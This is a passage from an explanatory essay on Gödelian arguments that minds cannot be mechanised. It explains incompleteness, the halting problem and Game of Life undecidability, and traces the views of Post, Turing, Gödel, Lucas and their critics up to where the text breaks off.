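# Gödelian arguments that minds and living things cannot be formalised

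## Formal systems, computers and Gödel's theorems

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. A Gödelian argument against mechanism uses this theorem to argue that no computer can match the mind of a mathematician. The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave the argument its best-known form in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived it in 1989. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a related claim about organisms, that no computer can fully simulate a living thing, and later theorists have made similar claims about evolution and the universe as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* reports a wide consensus that the arguments about the mind fail.

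### Formal systems

A formal system has an exact language, a set of axioms, and rules of inference for getting new statements from old ones. Everything in it is precise enough for a computer to check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and order, and the usual logical words ("not", "and", "if … then", "for every", "there is"). The number 2 is SS0. Among the axioms are these:

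- S(x) ≠ 0
- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

These axioms already prove that 1 + 1 = 2. By the third axiom, S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), which equals SS0 by the second.

PA also has an induction axiom for every formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and if φ holds of S(x) whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many formulas and so infinitely many axioms, but recognising an axiom is routine. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Checking a proof is therefore also routine, although finding one may take genius.

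What follows relies on three properties of formal systems. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, so it is useless. A system is *sound* if it proves only true statements. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods (an example is given below). A system is *complete* if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its denial.

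Some formal systems are complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for Euclidean geometry. Gödel's theorems apply to systems that can handle both addition and multiplication of whole numbers. PA is much stronger than the first theorem requires, since the theorem already applies to Robinson arithmetic, a fragment of PA with seven axioms and no induction.

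### Turing machines

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. A Turing machine is a simplified digital computer with unlimited time and memory. A single *universal* Turing machine can run the program of any other.

Turing argued that his machines could do anything a person can do with pencil and paper by following a finite list of exact instructions, without insight or ingenuity. Alonzo Church independently made an equivalent proposal, and the claim is now called the Church–Turing thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) stresses that "computation" in 1936 meant the work of human clerks. The thesis leaves open whether a brain or a cell, considered as a physical object, does only what a Turing machine could calculate.

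Gödel found Church's version of the thesis unconvincing and accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's. The thesis mattered to him because his 1931 proof covered one particular system and its extensions. Turing's analysis made it possible to define "any formal system" exactly and state the theorems in full generality.

Every formal system can be turned into a Turing machine that prints its theorems, and a machine that prints arithmetical sentences can be turned into a formal system. In the first case, a program generates every possible list of formulas in order of length, keeps the ones that are proofs, and prints their last lines. Left running, it prints everything the system proves. In the second case, the system's axioms are the first sentence the program prints, the second sentence joined to itself by "and", the third written out three times in the same way, and so on. Anyone can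 check a candidate axiom by counting the repetitions, running the program until it has printed that many sentences, and comparing the last one with the repeated sentence. The resulting system proves what the program prints and whatever follows logically from that. The philosopher and logician Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, calls this correspondence a basic theorem of the subject. So the claim that no formal system captures what mathematicians can prove is the same as the claim that no Turing machine matches mathematicians.

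Listing the statements a system can prove is easier than deciding whether a given statement is provable. The listing program will eventually print every provable statement, but it keeps running, and if a statement hasn't appeared yet, we can't tell from the wait so far whether it ever will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the abstract core of Gödel's first theorem is that a program can list the members of some sets although no program can decide, for every candidate, whether it belongs.

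### Building the Gödel sentence

For any formal system F that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, Gödel found a way to write down a specific sentence about whole numbers that F cannot prove if F is consistent. The construction has three stages.

**Formulas can be coded as numbers.** Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be coded as the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 into primes recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be coded the same way. Any coding works if a computer can translate in both directions.

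**Arithmetic can express provability.** Checking a proof is mechanical, so it corresponds to a calculation on code numbers, which arithmetic can express. There is a formula Prf(x, y) that is true exactly when x codes a proof in F of the formula with code y. For any two particular numbers, F proves Prf of them if it is true and proves its negation if it is false. The formula Prov(y), defined as "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)", expresses that the formula with code y has a proof in F. Whenever F proves A, it also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), where ⌜A⌝ is the code number of A, because F can verify the particular proof. When A has no proof, F may be unable to prove that it has none, because there are infinitely many candidates to rule out and checking them one at a time never finishes.

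**Self-reference.** Let sub(n) be the code of the formula obtained by taking the formula with code n and putting the numeral for n in place of its free variable. This is another routine calculation. Now pick any property of numbers that the language can express, A(x). Form the formula A(sub(x)), call its code b, and substitute b for x. The result is the sentence A(sub(b)). But sub(b) is, by definition, the code of precisely that sentence. Call the sentence D, and F proves

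D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ↔ means "if and only if". This is the diagonal lemma. Choosing "not Prov(x)" for A(x) gives the Gödel sentence of F:

G(F) ↔ not Prov(⌜G(F)⌝).

Popular accounts describe G(F) as a sentence that says it is itself unprovable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about this description, since the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence are true or false together. G(F) states that no whole number has a certain complicated arithmetical property.

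### The first incompleteness theorem

Suppose F proves G(F). Then some number codes the proof, and F can verify this, so F proves Prov(⌜G(F)⌝). But F also proves the equivalence above, so from G(F) it derives "not Prov(⌜G(F)⌝)", which is a contradiction. So if F is consistent, F does not prove G(F).

G(F) is true exactly when no number codes a proof of it. If F is consistent, there is no such number, so G(F) is true.

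Might F prove the denial of G(F) instead? Then F would prove that some number codes a proof of G(F), while also proving, for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on, that this particular number does not. Strange as that is, it is not a flat contradiction, since F never gets to put the infinitely many cases together. Gödel therefore had to assume a little more than consistency for this half of the theorem. (The modern version of his assumption is that F proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property".)

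In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, R, which is equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R in F there is a proof of R's denial with a smaller code number. Suppose a consistent F proves R, by a proof with code n. Then no number below n codes a proof of the denial, and F can prove this by checking each one. So F disproves R, which contradicts its consistency. Suppose instead that F proves the denial of R, by a proof with code m. Then no number up to m codes a proof of R, and F can prove this in the same way. F can therefore prove that any proof of R would have a code larger than m, the code of a proof of the denial. So F proves R, which again contradicts its consistency. A consistent F can therefore neither prove nor disprove R.

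G(F) can be proved in other formal systems. For example, adding it to F as an axiom gives a system that proves it in one line. The new system is also a formal system, so it has its own Gödel sentence, and adding that one produces a system with another. Adding any list of axioms that a computer could generate still leaves the system incomplete, as long as it stays consistent.

### The second theorem, and what anyone can see

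A system's consistency is also an arithmetical statement. Con(F) is the sentence "not Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)", since an inconsistent system proves everything, 0 = 1 included. Now look again at the argument that a consistent F does not prove G(F). It is elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, and a system with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs can carry it out itself. So F proves

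Con(F) → G(F).

If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G(F) in one more step. But a consistent F does not prove G(F), so it does not prove Con(F) either. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Showing that F "can carry it out itself" takes a good deal of work. Gödel only sketched the proof, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed one in 1939. The result also depends on how a formula expresses provability. If the consistency statement uses Rosser's modified notion of provability, F does prove it. The full proof for the ordinary notion is now routine enough for software to check, as Saitou and Noguchi (2026) have done in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*.

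The theorem also supplies the promised example of a consistent but unsound system, which is PA with the denial of Con(PA) added as an axiom. If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, so the enlarged system is unsound. It is still consistent, because deriving a contradiction from the new axiom would amount to proving Con(PA) inside PA, which the theorem rules out.

The most important formula for the debate about minds is Con(F) → G(F), which means that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. A person can see that this conditional holds by following Gödel's proof, but F also proves it, so the person has no advantage over the system so far. To assert G(F) outright, the person needs an independent reason to believe that F is consistent.

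There are reasons to believe that PA is consistent. Its axioms look plainly true of the whole numbers, and Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency in 1936 using a form of induction that PA itself lacks. Second-order arithmetic, which adds sets of numbers, also proves Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and Koellner follows the pattern into set theory. But each of these proofs rests on a system whose own consistency needs support, and none of them helps someone who is given an arbitrary F, perhaps the output of an enormous program that nobody understands.

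### The halting problem

No program can determine, for every formal system, whether that system is consistent. This follows from a more general fact about programs.

The halting problem is the problem of deciding, for any given program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no program solves it. Suppose some program H did. Use H as a subroutine in a new program q, which takes as its input the text of a program p and does the following:

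1. It calls H to find out whether p would halt when given its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, q halts at once.

If q runs on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist. Stephen Kleene published this argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Textbooks routinely credit the argument to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never mentions halting and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing did prove that closely related problems are undecidable, including whether a machine ever prints a given symbol.

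"Undecidable" here describes the whole class of questions, and means that no single method answers all of them correctly. Many programs obviously halt or obviously loop, and the proof doesn't show that any particular program is beyond analysis.

Consistency is also undecidable. For any program p, we can form a new system by adding the axiom "p never halts" to PA. If p halts, PA can prove that it does by writing out the finite run, so the new system is inconsistent. If p never halts, the new axiom is true and the system is consistent (taking PA to be sound). A program that tested systems for consistency would therefore solve the halting problem.

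Incompleteness also follows from the halting problem. Suppose a sound formal system could prove "p never halts" for every program p that runs forever. One could then decide whether any program p halts by running it while listing the system's theorems, until either p stopped or the theorem "p never halts" appeared. No method can decide this for every program, so every sound formal system cannot prove some true statements of the form "p never halts".

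### Simulating a system and predicting its fate

A computer can simulate some systems whose long-run behaviour is undecidable, though people sometimes take undecidability to rule this out. To simulate a system is to compute its successive states from its rules and starting state, to a stated accuracy. A computer can do this for any finite starting pattern in the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, but no algorithm can determine the long-run fate of every such pattern.

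Life takes place on an infinite square grid. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell is live next time if it has exactly three live neighbours now, or if it is live now and has exactly two. That is the entire physics of this little world, and it fits into a few lines of Python:

```python
from collections import Counter

def step(live):
    counts = Counter((x + dx, y + dy)
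                     for x, y in live
                     for dx in (-1, 0, 1) for dy in (-1, 0, 1)
                     if (dx, dy) != (0, 0))
    return {c for c, n in counts.items()
            if n == 3 or (n == 2 and c in live)}
```

The function takes the set of live cells and returns the set at the next step. Given enough time and memory, applying it repeatedly simulates any number of steps without error.

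Some patterns are easy to predict. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, noted that one or two live cells, wherever they sit, vanish on the first tick. A two-by-two block never changes, since each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. Other patterns keep changing for thousands of steps. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) holds that for some of them, the only way to learn the outcome seems to be to run them. That may well be right, but it is an observation about difficulty. Mathematicians have proved the more definite result that no program can decide, for every finite starting pattern, whether it eventually dies out.

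The proof uses the halting problem. Life can simulate any Turing machine, using streams of moving patterns as signals. In the book *Winning Ways*, Conway and his co-authors showed how to translate a halting question into a Life pattern that dies out completely in only one of the two cases. A program that could predict whether any given pattern dies out would therefore solve the halting problem. Eppstein (2009) states in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, using the book's term, that it is undecidable whether a given pattern "fades" or keeps some living cells forever. The computer running the `step` function always computes the next state correctly, and if a pattern dies, the simulation will eventually show it. But simulation cannot, in general, establish that a pattern still alive after a trillion steps will never die.

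Undecidability here requires an infinite grid. A finite board has finitely many states, so a pattern must eventually repeat one and then cycle. Running the pattern until it repeats a state therefore settles its fate, as *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) observes. This would take too long in practice on all but small boards (a ten-by-ten board already has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰), but the pattern's fate is still decidable.

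Some facts about the long-run behaviour of Conway's Game of Life can be proved despite undecidability. Gan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, studied the configurations that can still appear after any number of steps, however large. They constructed two finite patterns that each occur in some such configuration, and proved that no such configuration contains both.

### Matching outputs, copying a process, knowing the machine

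"Could a computer be a mind?" runs together three questions, and Gödel's theorems bear on them very differently.

The version of mechanism that matters for the Gödelian arguments is about outputs. It holds that some Turing machine proves exactly the mathematical statements an idealised human mind could prove. Koellner confines himself to this version and sets aside creativity, moral judgement and falling in love. The mind he describes is so idealised that it knows logical truths with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Lucas and Penrose need at least this version of mechanism to be false, because they claim that, for any given machine, mathematicians can establish truths that it cannot.

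Two systems can give the same outputs while working in very different ways. LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, a page kept by Life enthusiasts, describes computers built from colliding patterns in the Game of Life that calculate primes and Fibonacci numbers. A pocket calculator can print the same numbers without any such patterns. Similarly, a program that listed every theorem a mathematician could ever prove, in order of proof length, would match the mathematician's results without working as any mathematician does. Matching outputs therefore would not show that the program reproduces human thought or has any experience of understanding. A mismatch would show that it does not reproduce the mathematician's thought process, since a perfect copy would have the same outputs.

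If some machine matches the mind, an idealised mathematician can never prove that machine sound. Suppose a system F proves exactly what the mathematician can prove, and the mathematician can also prove that F is sound. Soundness implies consistency, so the mathematician can prove Con(F). By the second theorem F cannot prove Con(F), so the two do not match after all. Gödel accepted that a matching machine might still exist. In 1951 he concluded only that either no machine matches the mind or some truths lie beyond all human proof, or both. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion in 1967, arguing that, for all anyone has shown, he might be a Turing machine and be unable to find out which one.

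## What Post, Turing and Gödel concluded about the mind, 1941–1951

Emil Post, Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel had each found a gap in the argument that mathematicians outdo machines by the time Lucas published his version in 1961. Only Turing's reply was then in print. Post's remarks appeared in 1965 and Gödel's lecture in 1995.

### Post's theorem and his second thoughts

Post, a Polish-born American logician, arrived at incompleteness during a fellowship year at Princeton in 1920–21, ten years before Gödel's paper, but didn't publish it. An essay on his life in *Inference* (2018) gives several reasons, including his difficulty in getting his thesis into print, his hope of developing the ideas further, and the onset of his bipolar disorder that year. In 1941 he wrote an account of the work and sent it to the *American Journal of Mathematics*. Its editor, Hermann Weyl, was sympathetic but rejected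 it because the journal was not the place for historical accounts. Post's former student Martin Davis published it in 1965.

Post worked with sets of rules for rewriting strings of symbols. A formal system is one example, and the strings it generates are its theorems. No single system L can correctly list every fact of the form "the rules R never generate the string s". To see why, suppose that everything L lists is true. By running L and checking its output, we can write a set of rules D that generates the description of R exactly when L lists "R never generates its own description". If L ever listed "D never generates its own description", D would generate it, and the statement would be false. So L never lists that statement, which means that D never generates its own description, and the statement is true. Anyone who follows the argument can therefore identify a truth that L never lists.

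Post concluded that logic is "essentially creative". He wrote that no machine would ever give a complete logic, because once someone had built it, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, notes that Post claimed to have had this idea by 1924. But a few pages later in the same manuscript, Post rejected the conclusion that man is not a machine. He wrote that it follows only that "man cannot construct a machine which can do all the thinking he can". To illustrate this, he imagined a mechanical man who proves the same theorem about his own mental acts.

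A machine can follow the reasoning about D as well as a person can. Given the text of L, it can write out D and the statement that L misses. But the reasoning doesn't assure either of them that L lists only truths. If L lists any falsehoods, it may have listed that statement about D, in which case the statement is false and the person who asserts it is wrong.

Even Post's weaker conclusion goes slightly too far. Someone might build a machine equal to the human mind by trial and error without being able to prove that its theorems are true, and the argument about D would then not apply, because it starts from such a proof. The argument shows only that no one could both build such a machine and prove it correct.

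Post's manuscript "Absolutely Unsolvable Problems and Relatively Undecidable Propositions" distinguishes between problems and single propositions. Post called a problem absolutely unsolvable if no method that humans can follow answers every case of it. A single proposition is undecidable only relative to some system, and may be provable or refutable in another. Absolute unsolvability depends on his hypothesis that his rewriting rules capture every finite procedure a person could carry out. He insisted on calling it a hypothesis, and in a 1936 letter to Alonzo Church he wondered whether people understood their own powers well enough to be sure of it.

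### Turing's plea for fair play

In 1947 Turing lectured on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Near the end, he raised an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones without sometimes failing to answer. On this argument, a mathematician faced with a hard formula would look for new methods of proof, and so ought to reach a decision eventually.

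Turing replied that the comparison is unfair because we forgive mathematicians the blunders they make when trying out new methods, but allow the machine none. We could instead build a machine that always answers and is occasionally wrong. He concluded from the theorems that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but they do not establish how intelligent a machine could be if it were not expected to be infallible.

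A small program (not Turing's own example) shows how much a machine can gain from being allowed to make mistakes. For every program p, it outputs the claim that p never halts. It also runs all these programs, a few steps of each at a time, and withdraws the claim about p if p halts. It eventually withdraws every false claim and never withdraws a true one, so in the long run it is right about every p. No infallible machine can achieve this, because it must establish each answer before giving it. However, an observer cannot tell, in general, which of the program's remaining claims are final.

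This reply works well against arguments that compare machines with actual mathematicians. It is weaker against a claim about an idealised mind that asserts only what it has proved, because a guess that hasn't yet been refuted isn't a proof. But anyone who argues from an idealised mind instead must explain how we know so much about it, including that it never proves a falsehood.

Turing came back to the subject in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he called it the "mathematical objection". According to Krajewski, this is the first printed mention of the Gödelian argument in any form. Turing treated it as something people were already saying. He preferred his own theorem to Gödel's here, because it speaks about machines directly. Suppose we put yes-or-no questions to a machine M, and one of them describes a second machine and asks whether that machine will ever answer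 "yes" to anything. We can design the second machine around M so that M is bound to fail:

- If M answers "no", the second machine answers "yes".
- If M answers "yes", the second machine never does.
- If M stays silent, the second machine waits forever, so the correct answer is "no", and M has failed to give it.

Turing's short answer was that the theorem establishes limits for each particular machine, but people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He did not think this settled the matter. He accepted that when a machine gives a definite answer to its critical question, we know the answer is wrong, and that our feeling of superiority is genuine. But he thought we make too many mistakes ourselves to be very pleased about it. He added that we can triumph over only one machine at a time, not all machines at once. For any given machine there might be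 cleverer people, and then other machines cleverer again.

His point about one machine at a time does not refute the claim, which Lucas later made, that a person could beat any machine, given a turn with each. The three cases above show the difficulty with that claim. Once M has answered, we know the right answer is the opposite. If M has not answered, we can say "no" with confidence only if we know that it never will, and no general method can determine whether a machine will ever answer.

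Turing conceded more in a BBC radio talk in about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that any machine, however we construct it, will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. But the machine is more reliable, and Turing thought mathematicians could not sometimes hit on an entirely new method without also making mistakes. He expected that there would be machines that also made mistakes and sometimes found new methods. He admitted that he could not state this prediction exactly, but he meant that a machine's statements would be true often enough to deserve about as much attention as a person's. Producing every true statement sooner or later would not be enough, because a machine that prints all possible statements does that, and its verdicts are worthless.

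### The Gibbs lecture

Gödel said most about the matter in the Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, which Gödel gave at Brown University on 26 December 1951. Unlike Turing, he was concerned with mathematics free of error. His argument involves three collections of arithmetical sentences, and the letters here follow Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*:

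- F contains the sentences that a given formal system proves. (The same letter names the system.)
- K contains the absolutely provable sentences, those an idealised human mind could prove by any method it can see to be correct.
- T contains the true sentences.

Gödel called T mathematics in the objective sense and K mathematics in the subjective sense. He assumed that every arithmetical sentence is either true or false, and that whatever is absolutely provable is true. He then made three claims.

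**No sound system proves every truth.** If F is sound, Con(F) is true, but by the second incompleteness theorem F does not prove it. Con(F) therefore belongs to T but not to F. This claim is a theorem and is not about human minds.

**If we can prove that F is sound, we can prove more than F does.** We can prove everything F proves by checking F's proof and adding that F is sound. We can also prove Con(F), which F cannot. So K contains all of F and at least one more sentence. Gödel argued that a person contradicts himself if he presents a list of axioms and rules, claims to see with mathematical certainty that they are all correct, and adds that they contain all of mathematics. Seeing that the axioms are correct gives him an insight that doesn't follow from them.

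K goes beyond every system in the sequence from PA through second-order and third-order arithmetic into set theory, if we can recognise them all as sound. But there may be a sound system outside this sequence that nobody could recognise as sound. Gödel saw that we therefore can't conclude that K goes beyond every F, so he kept the condition.

**Either no machine matches the mind, or some truths are beyond human proof, or both.** Suppose some system F\* proves exactly the sentences in K, the absolutely provable ones. Everything in K is true, so F\* is sound, and Con(F\*) is true but F\* does not prove it. Con(F\*) is therefore not absolutely provable. Nor is its negation, which is false. This makes Con(F\*) absolutely undecidable, meaning that no human proof could settle it. So if there are no absolutely undecidable sentences, there is no such F\*.

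This is Gödel's disjunction, which he called a "mathematically established fact". But as Koellner points out, absolute provability is a far less definite notion than truth or provability in a system, and logicians disagree even on its basic principles. Since Gödel, logicians have proposed candidate principles and formally proved the disjunction from them.

In the lecture, Gödel calls the absolutely undecidable sentences "absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems". A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as x² − 2y² = 1, to be solved in whole numbers. By a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, the consistency of any given system can be restated as the claim that a particular Diophantine equation has no solution. So if some machine does match the idealised mind, there is a specific polynomial equation that has no whole-number solution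 but that no human could ever prove has none.

### A machine that nobody could prove correct

The derivation does not rule out F\* as long as we cannot prove F\* sound. Gödel concluded that a mind equal to F\* would be a machine that could not fully understand its own workings and would mistake this inability for boundlessness. A person with such a mind could move up from system to system, see no end to the process, and take this as evidence of not being a machine, even though F\* had proved all the same theorems.

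In 1972 Gödel gave the logician Hao Wang a one-sentence summary of his position, which Krajewski quotes. Gödel said that nothing yet proved ruled out a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition, and that such a machine might "even be empirically discoverable". But nobody could prove that the machine was equivalent, or even that it yielded only correct theorems about the simplest class of arithmetical statements.

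The discovery would have to be empirical because experience can support a belief that no proof supports. Suppose engineers come across a program whose theorems, over several centuries, turn out to include everything that mathematicians manage to prove and nothing that they refute. That would be good inductive evidence that the program matches us, but nobody could turn it into a proof. If the program does match us, we cannot even prove that its simplest theorems are all true. The equation 0 = 1 is among the simplest statements, so such a proof would show that it is not a theorem, and therefore that the program is consistent. A consistent program cannot prove its own consistency, so we would have proved something that the program cannot, and it would not match us.

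Turing had already allowed for such machines in 1950. He at first wanted the word "machine" to cover one that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used largely experimental methods. He then limited his paper to digital computers, but a digital computer can run a program that nobody understands.

### What Gödel thought followed

Gödel believed that either half of the disjunction counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, he argued, then the brain cannot account for everything the mind does, because the brain has finitely many neurons and connections and seems to be a finite machine. We would then have to accept some kind of vitalism. If there are absolutely undecidable sentences, mathematics cannot be merely our own creation, since a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what he creates. Mathematical objects, or at least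 something in them, would have to exist independently of us.

Both steps need a premise that does not follow from the incompleteness theorems. Concluding that the mind surpasses the brain because it surpasses any machine requires assuming that the brain is, in effect, a Turing machine. Penrose later accepted the first half of the disjunction but concluded instead that the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate.

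John Conway's Game of Life seems to contradict the claim about creators. Conway invented its rules, but neither he nor anyone else has a general method for telling which patterns die out. Gödel foresaw this kind of objection in the lecture and used the example of engineers, who can't predict everything their machines will do. He answered that engineers build from material they did not create, and that if mathematicians do the same, then at least the material is objective. This is a fair answer to someone who says that mathematicians invent their axioms and then discover the consequences, but not to someone who denies that there is any fact of the matter about a sentence that no proof could settle. That denial rejects the assumption that every arithmetical sentence is true or false, which Gödel needed to derive the disjunction.

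Gödel was sure that the first half is true and the second false. He believed that no machine can match human reason, and that human reason can, in principle, settle every mathematical question. The second belief implies the first. If every arithmetical truth is absolutely provable, then K = T. No sound formal system proves all of T, so none proves exactly what is in K.

Much therefore depends on Gödel's reasons for thinking that no question is beyond us, and Wang recorded two. One was that reason would be irrational if it posed questions it could not answer while also insisting that only reason could answer them. The other was the state of the most fully developed parts of mathematics. In the theory of equations of the first and second degree, for example, beautiful and unexpected laws solve all the relevant problems. Gödel thought this justified general optimism.

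Neither reason is strong. Someone can ask a question without assuming that there is a way to answer it. And we tend to call a theory fully developed once all its problems have been solved, so the examples are a biased sample. The 1970 theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every Diophantine equation, whether it has a solution. It leaves open whether there is even one equation that human beings could never settle, so Gödel's optimism remains possible on that point. But it is a hope about the future of mathematics, and he did not present it as a proof.

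Gödel did think that a proof would come. According to Wang's record of their conversations, which Koellner quotes, the missing step was to resolve the "intensional paradoxes", which involve concepts that can apply to themselves. One example is the sentence "This sentence is not absolutely provable." If we could prove it, it would be true, and so we could not prove it. Therefore we cannot prove it. But that is what the sentence asserts, so we have just proved it. Anyone reasoning about everything the human mind can prove, including what it proves by that very reasoning, needs a principled way to avoid such contradictions. Gödel did not think that anyone had yet found one, and until someone did, he claimed to have established only the disjunction.

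### Gödel against Turing on the growth of the mind

In a short note of 1972, Gödel accused Turing of a philosophical error. Turing's 1936 analysis of computation had assumed that a person calculating can be in only finitely many states of mind. Gödel read this as an argument that mental procedures can never go beyond mechanical ones, and objected that the mind is not static. He held that as we use abstract concepts, we come to understand them more precisely and to understand new ones. The number of distinguishable states of mind may be finite at each stage but grow without limit. He thought something like this happens when set theorists find stronger and stronger axioms about infinite sets, though he admitted that nobody understood the process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

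The criticism does not apply to what Turing wrote in 1936, when he was describing a clerk following fixed instructions and made no claim about how mathematicians arrive at new concepts. He did not think of machines as static either. In his 1947 lecture he imagined a machine that rewrites its own instructions until they are unrecognisable, like a pupil who has learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, suggests that learning was Turing's real answer to the mathematical objection. A machine that learns a new method of proof in effect becomes a different Turing machine that can prove more theorems, and it can keep changing in this way.

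But growth alone does not exempt a mind or a machine from Gödel's theorem. If a program's own rules determine every change it makes to itself, then the original program, left running, produces everything its later versions will print. One Turing machine therefore produces the whole output, and if that output is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it has its own Gödel sentence. This argument doesn't cover a machine that learns from a teacher, since its output also depends on what the teacher tells it, but then the question is whether the teacher follows fixed rules. Gödel's objection succeeds only if the growth of mathematical concepts follows no fixed rule, and he had no proof of that.

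## Lucas's argument of 1961 and the replies to it

Ernest Nagel and James Newman suggested in their short popular book *Gödel's Proof* (1958) that the brain follows rules "far more powerful" than those of any machine yet conceived. The philosopher Hilary Putnam replied in 1960 that this was a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple".

Putnam considered a machine T that supposedly proves exactly what some mathematician can prove. Both the mathematician and T can prove that if T is consistent, then T's Gödel sentence is true. To do better than T, the mathematician must prove that T is consistent, which may be hopeless if T is complicated.

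Nagel and Newman answered that Putnam had "dogmatically" assumed that a machine could reproduce any consistency proof a person might find. Krajewski reads this reply as allowing from the start for non-mechanical human abilities. One can hold that view, but it doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem. Putnam also didn't need the assumption, because it was his opponents who had to give a reason to think that people can prove the consistency of every consistent machine, and they hadn't.

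J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, heard the same objection before he published. In *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), the text of a 1996 talk, he recalls that he first put his argument to Putnam in a bar in Princeton, and that Putnam objected that one would have to know the system was consistent. Lucas thought he could answer this, and read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959.

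### The argument

The published version, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has four steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. With enough paper, anyone could write these down as rules and axioms, so every machine corresponds to a formal system.
2. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
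3. If the system is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.

Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind, since for any machine there is a truth that a mind can produce but the machine cannot. He called the Gödel sentence "the Achilles' heel of the cybernetical machine". He accepted that machines do much arithmetic better than people, and did not claim that minds are better in general. He also accepted that someone could build a machine to imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour, but he denied that a single machine could imitate all of it. In the same way, for every number there is a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others. A single failure, however trivial, would show that the machine and the mind are different.

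Lucas thought that if people were machines, science would have to treat them as automata and not as moral agents. He believed his argument removed that threat.

### Machines that guess, learn or surprise their builders

Lucas's notion of a machine was broad enough to include one with a randomising device, as long as the device chose only among permitted operations. It might choose which theorem of Euclid to prove next, for example, but could not choose to "prove" something by an invalid method. Later techniques such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and parallel processing make no difference to the argument because, as Krajewski points out, they do not change which functions an idealised computer can compute.

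The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that departs further from a formal system. It would adopt unproved statements as provisional axioms, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and would drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine might adopt the denial of its own Gödel sentence and never drop it, because the denial is false but never leads to a contradiction. He added that if the machine adopts and drops axioms by definite rules, those rules define a larger formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence.

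The first answer shows that the machine needs good rules for choosing its guesses. The second is wrong if we count only the claims the machine never withdraws as its output. For example, the program described earlier guesses that every program runs forever and withdraws its mistakes. The claims it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, and no program can list those. Gödel's theorem applies only to sets of statements that a program can list. Putnam made this point in 1995, arguing that a program simulating mathematicians would have to be able to revise its claims about what it had proved, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

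Lucas also discussed Turing's suggestion that a sufficiently complex machine might behave unlike a simple one, much as a pile of fissile material behaves differently above its critical size. Lucas allowed that such a machine might begin to have a mind of its own, but said it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", because nobody could work out what it would do from the way it was built. If this applied to complicated computer programs, nobody could refute Lucas by building a program that matched the mind, since he could say it had ceased to be a machine. Krajewski therefore defines "machine" in advance as anything whose steps reduce to those of a Turing machine, so that such a program would count as a machine however surprising its behaviour.

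### What a machine proves, and whose mind it must match

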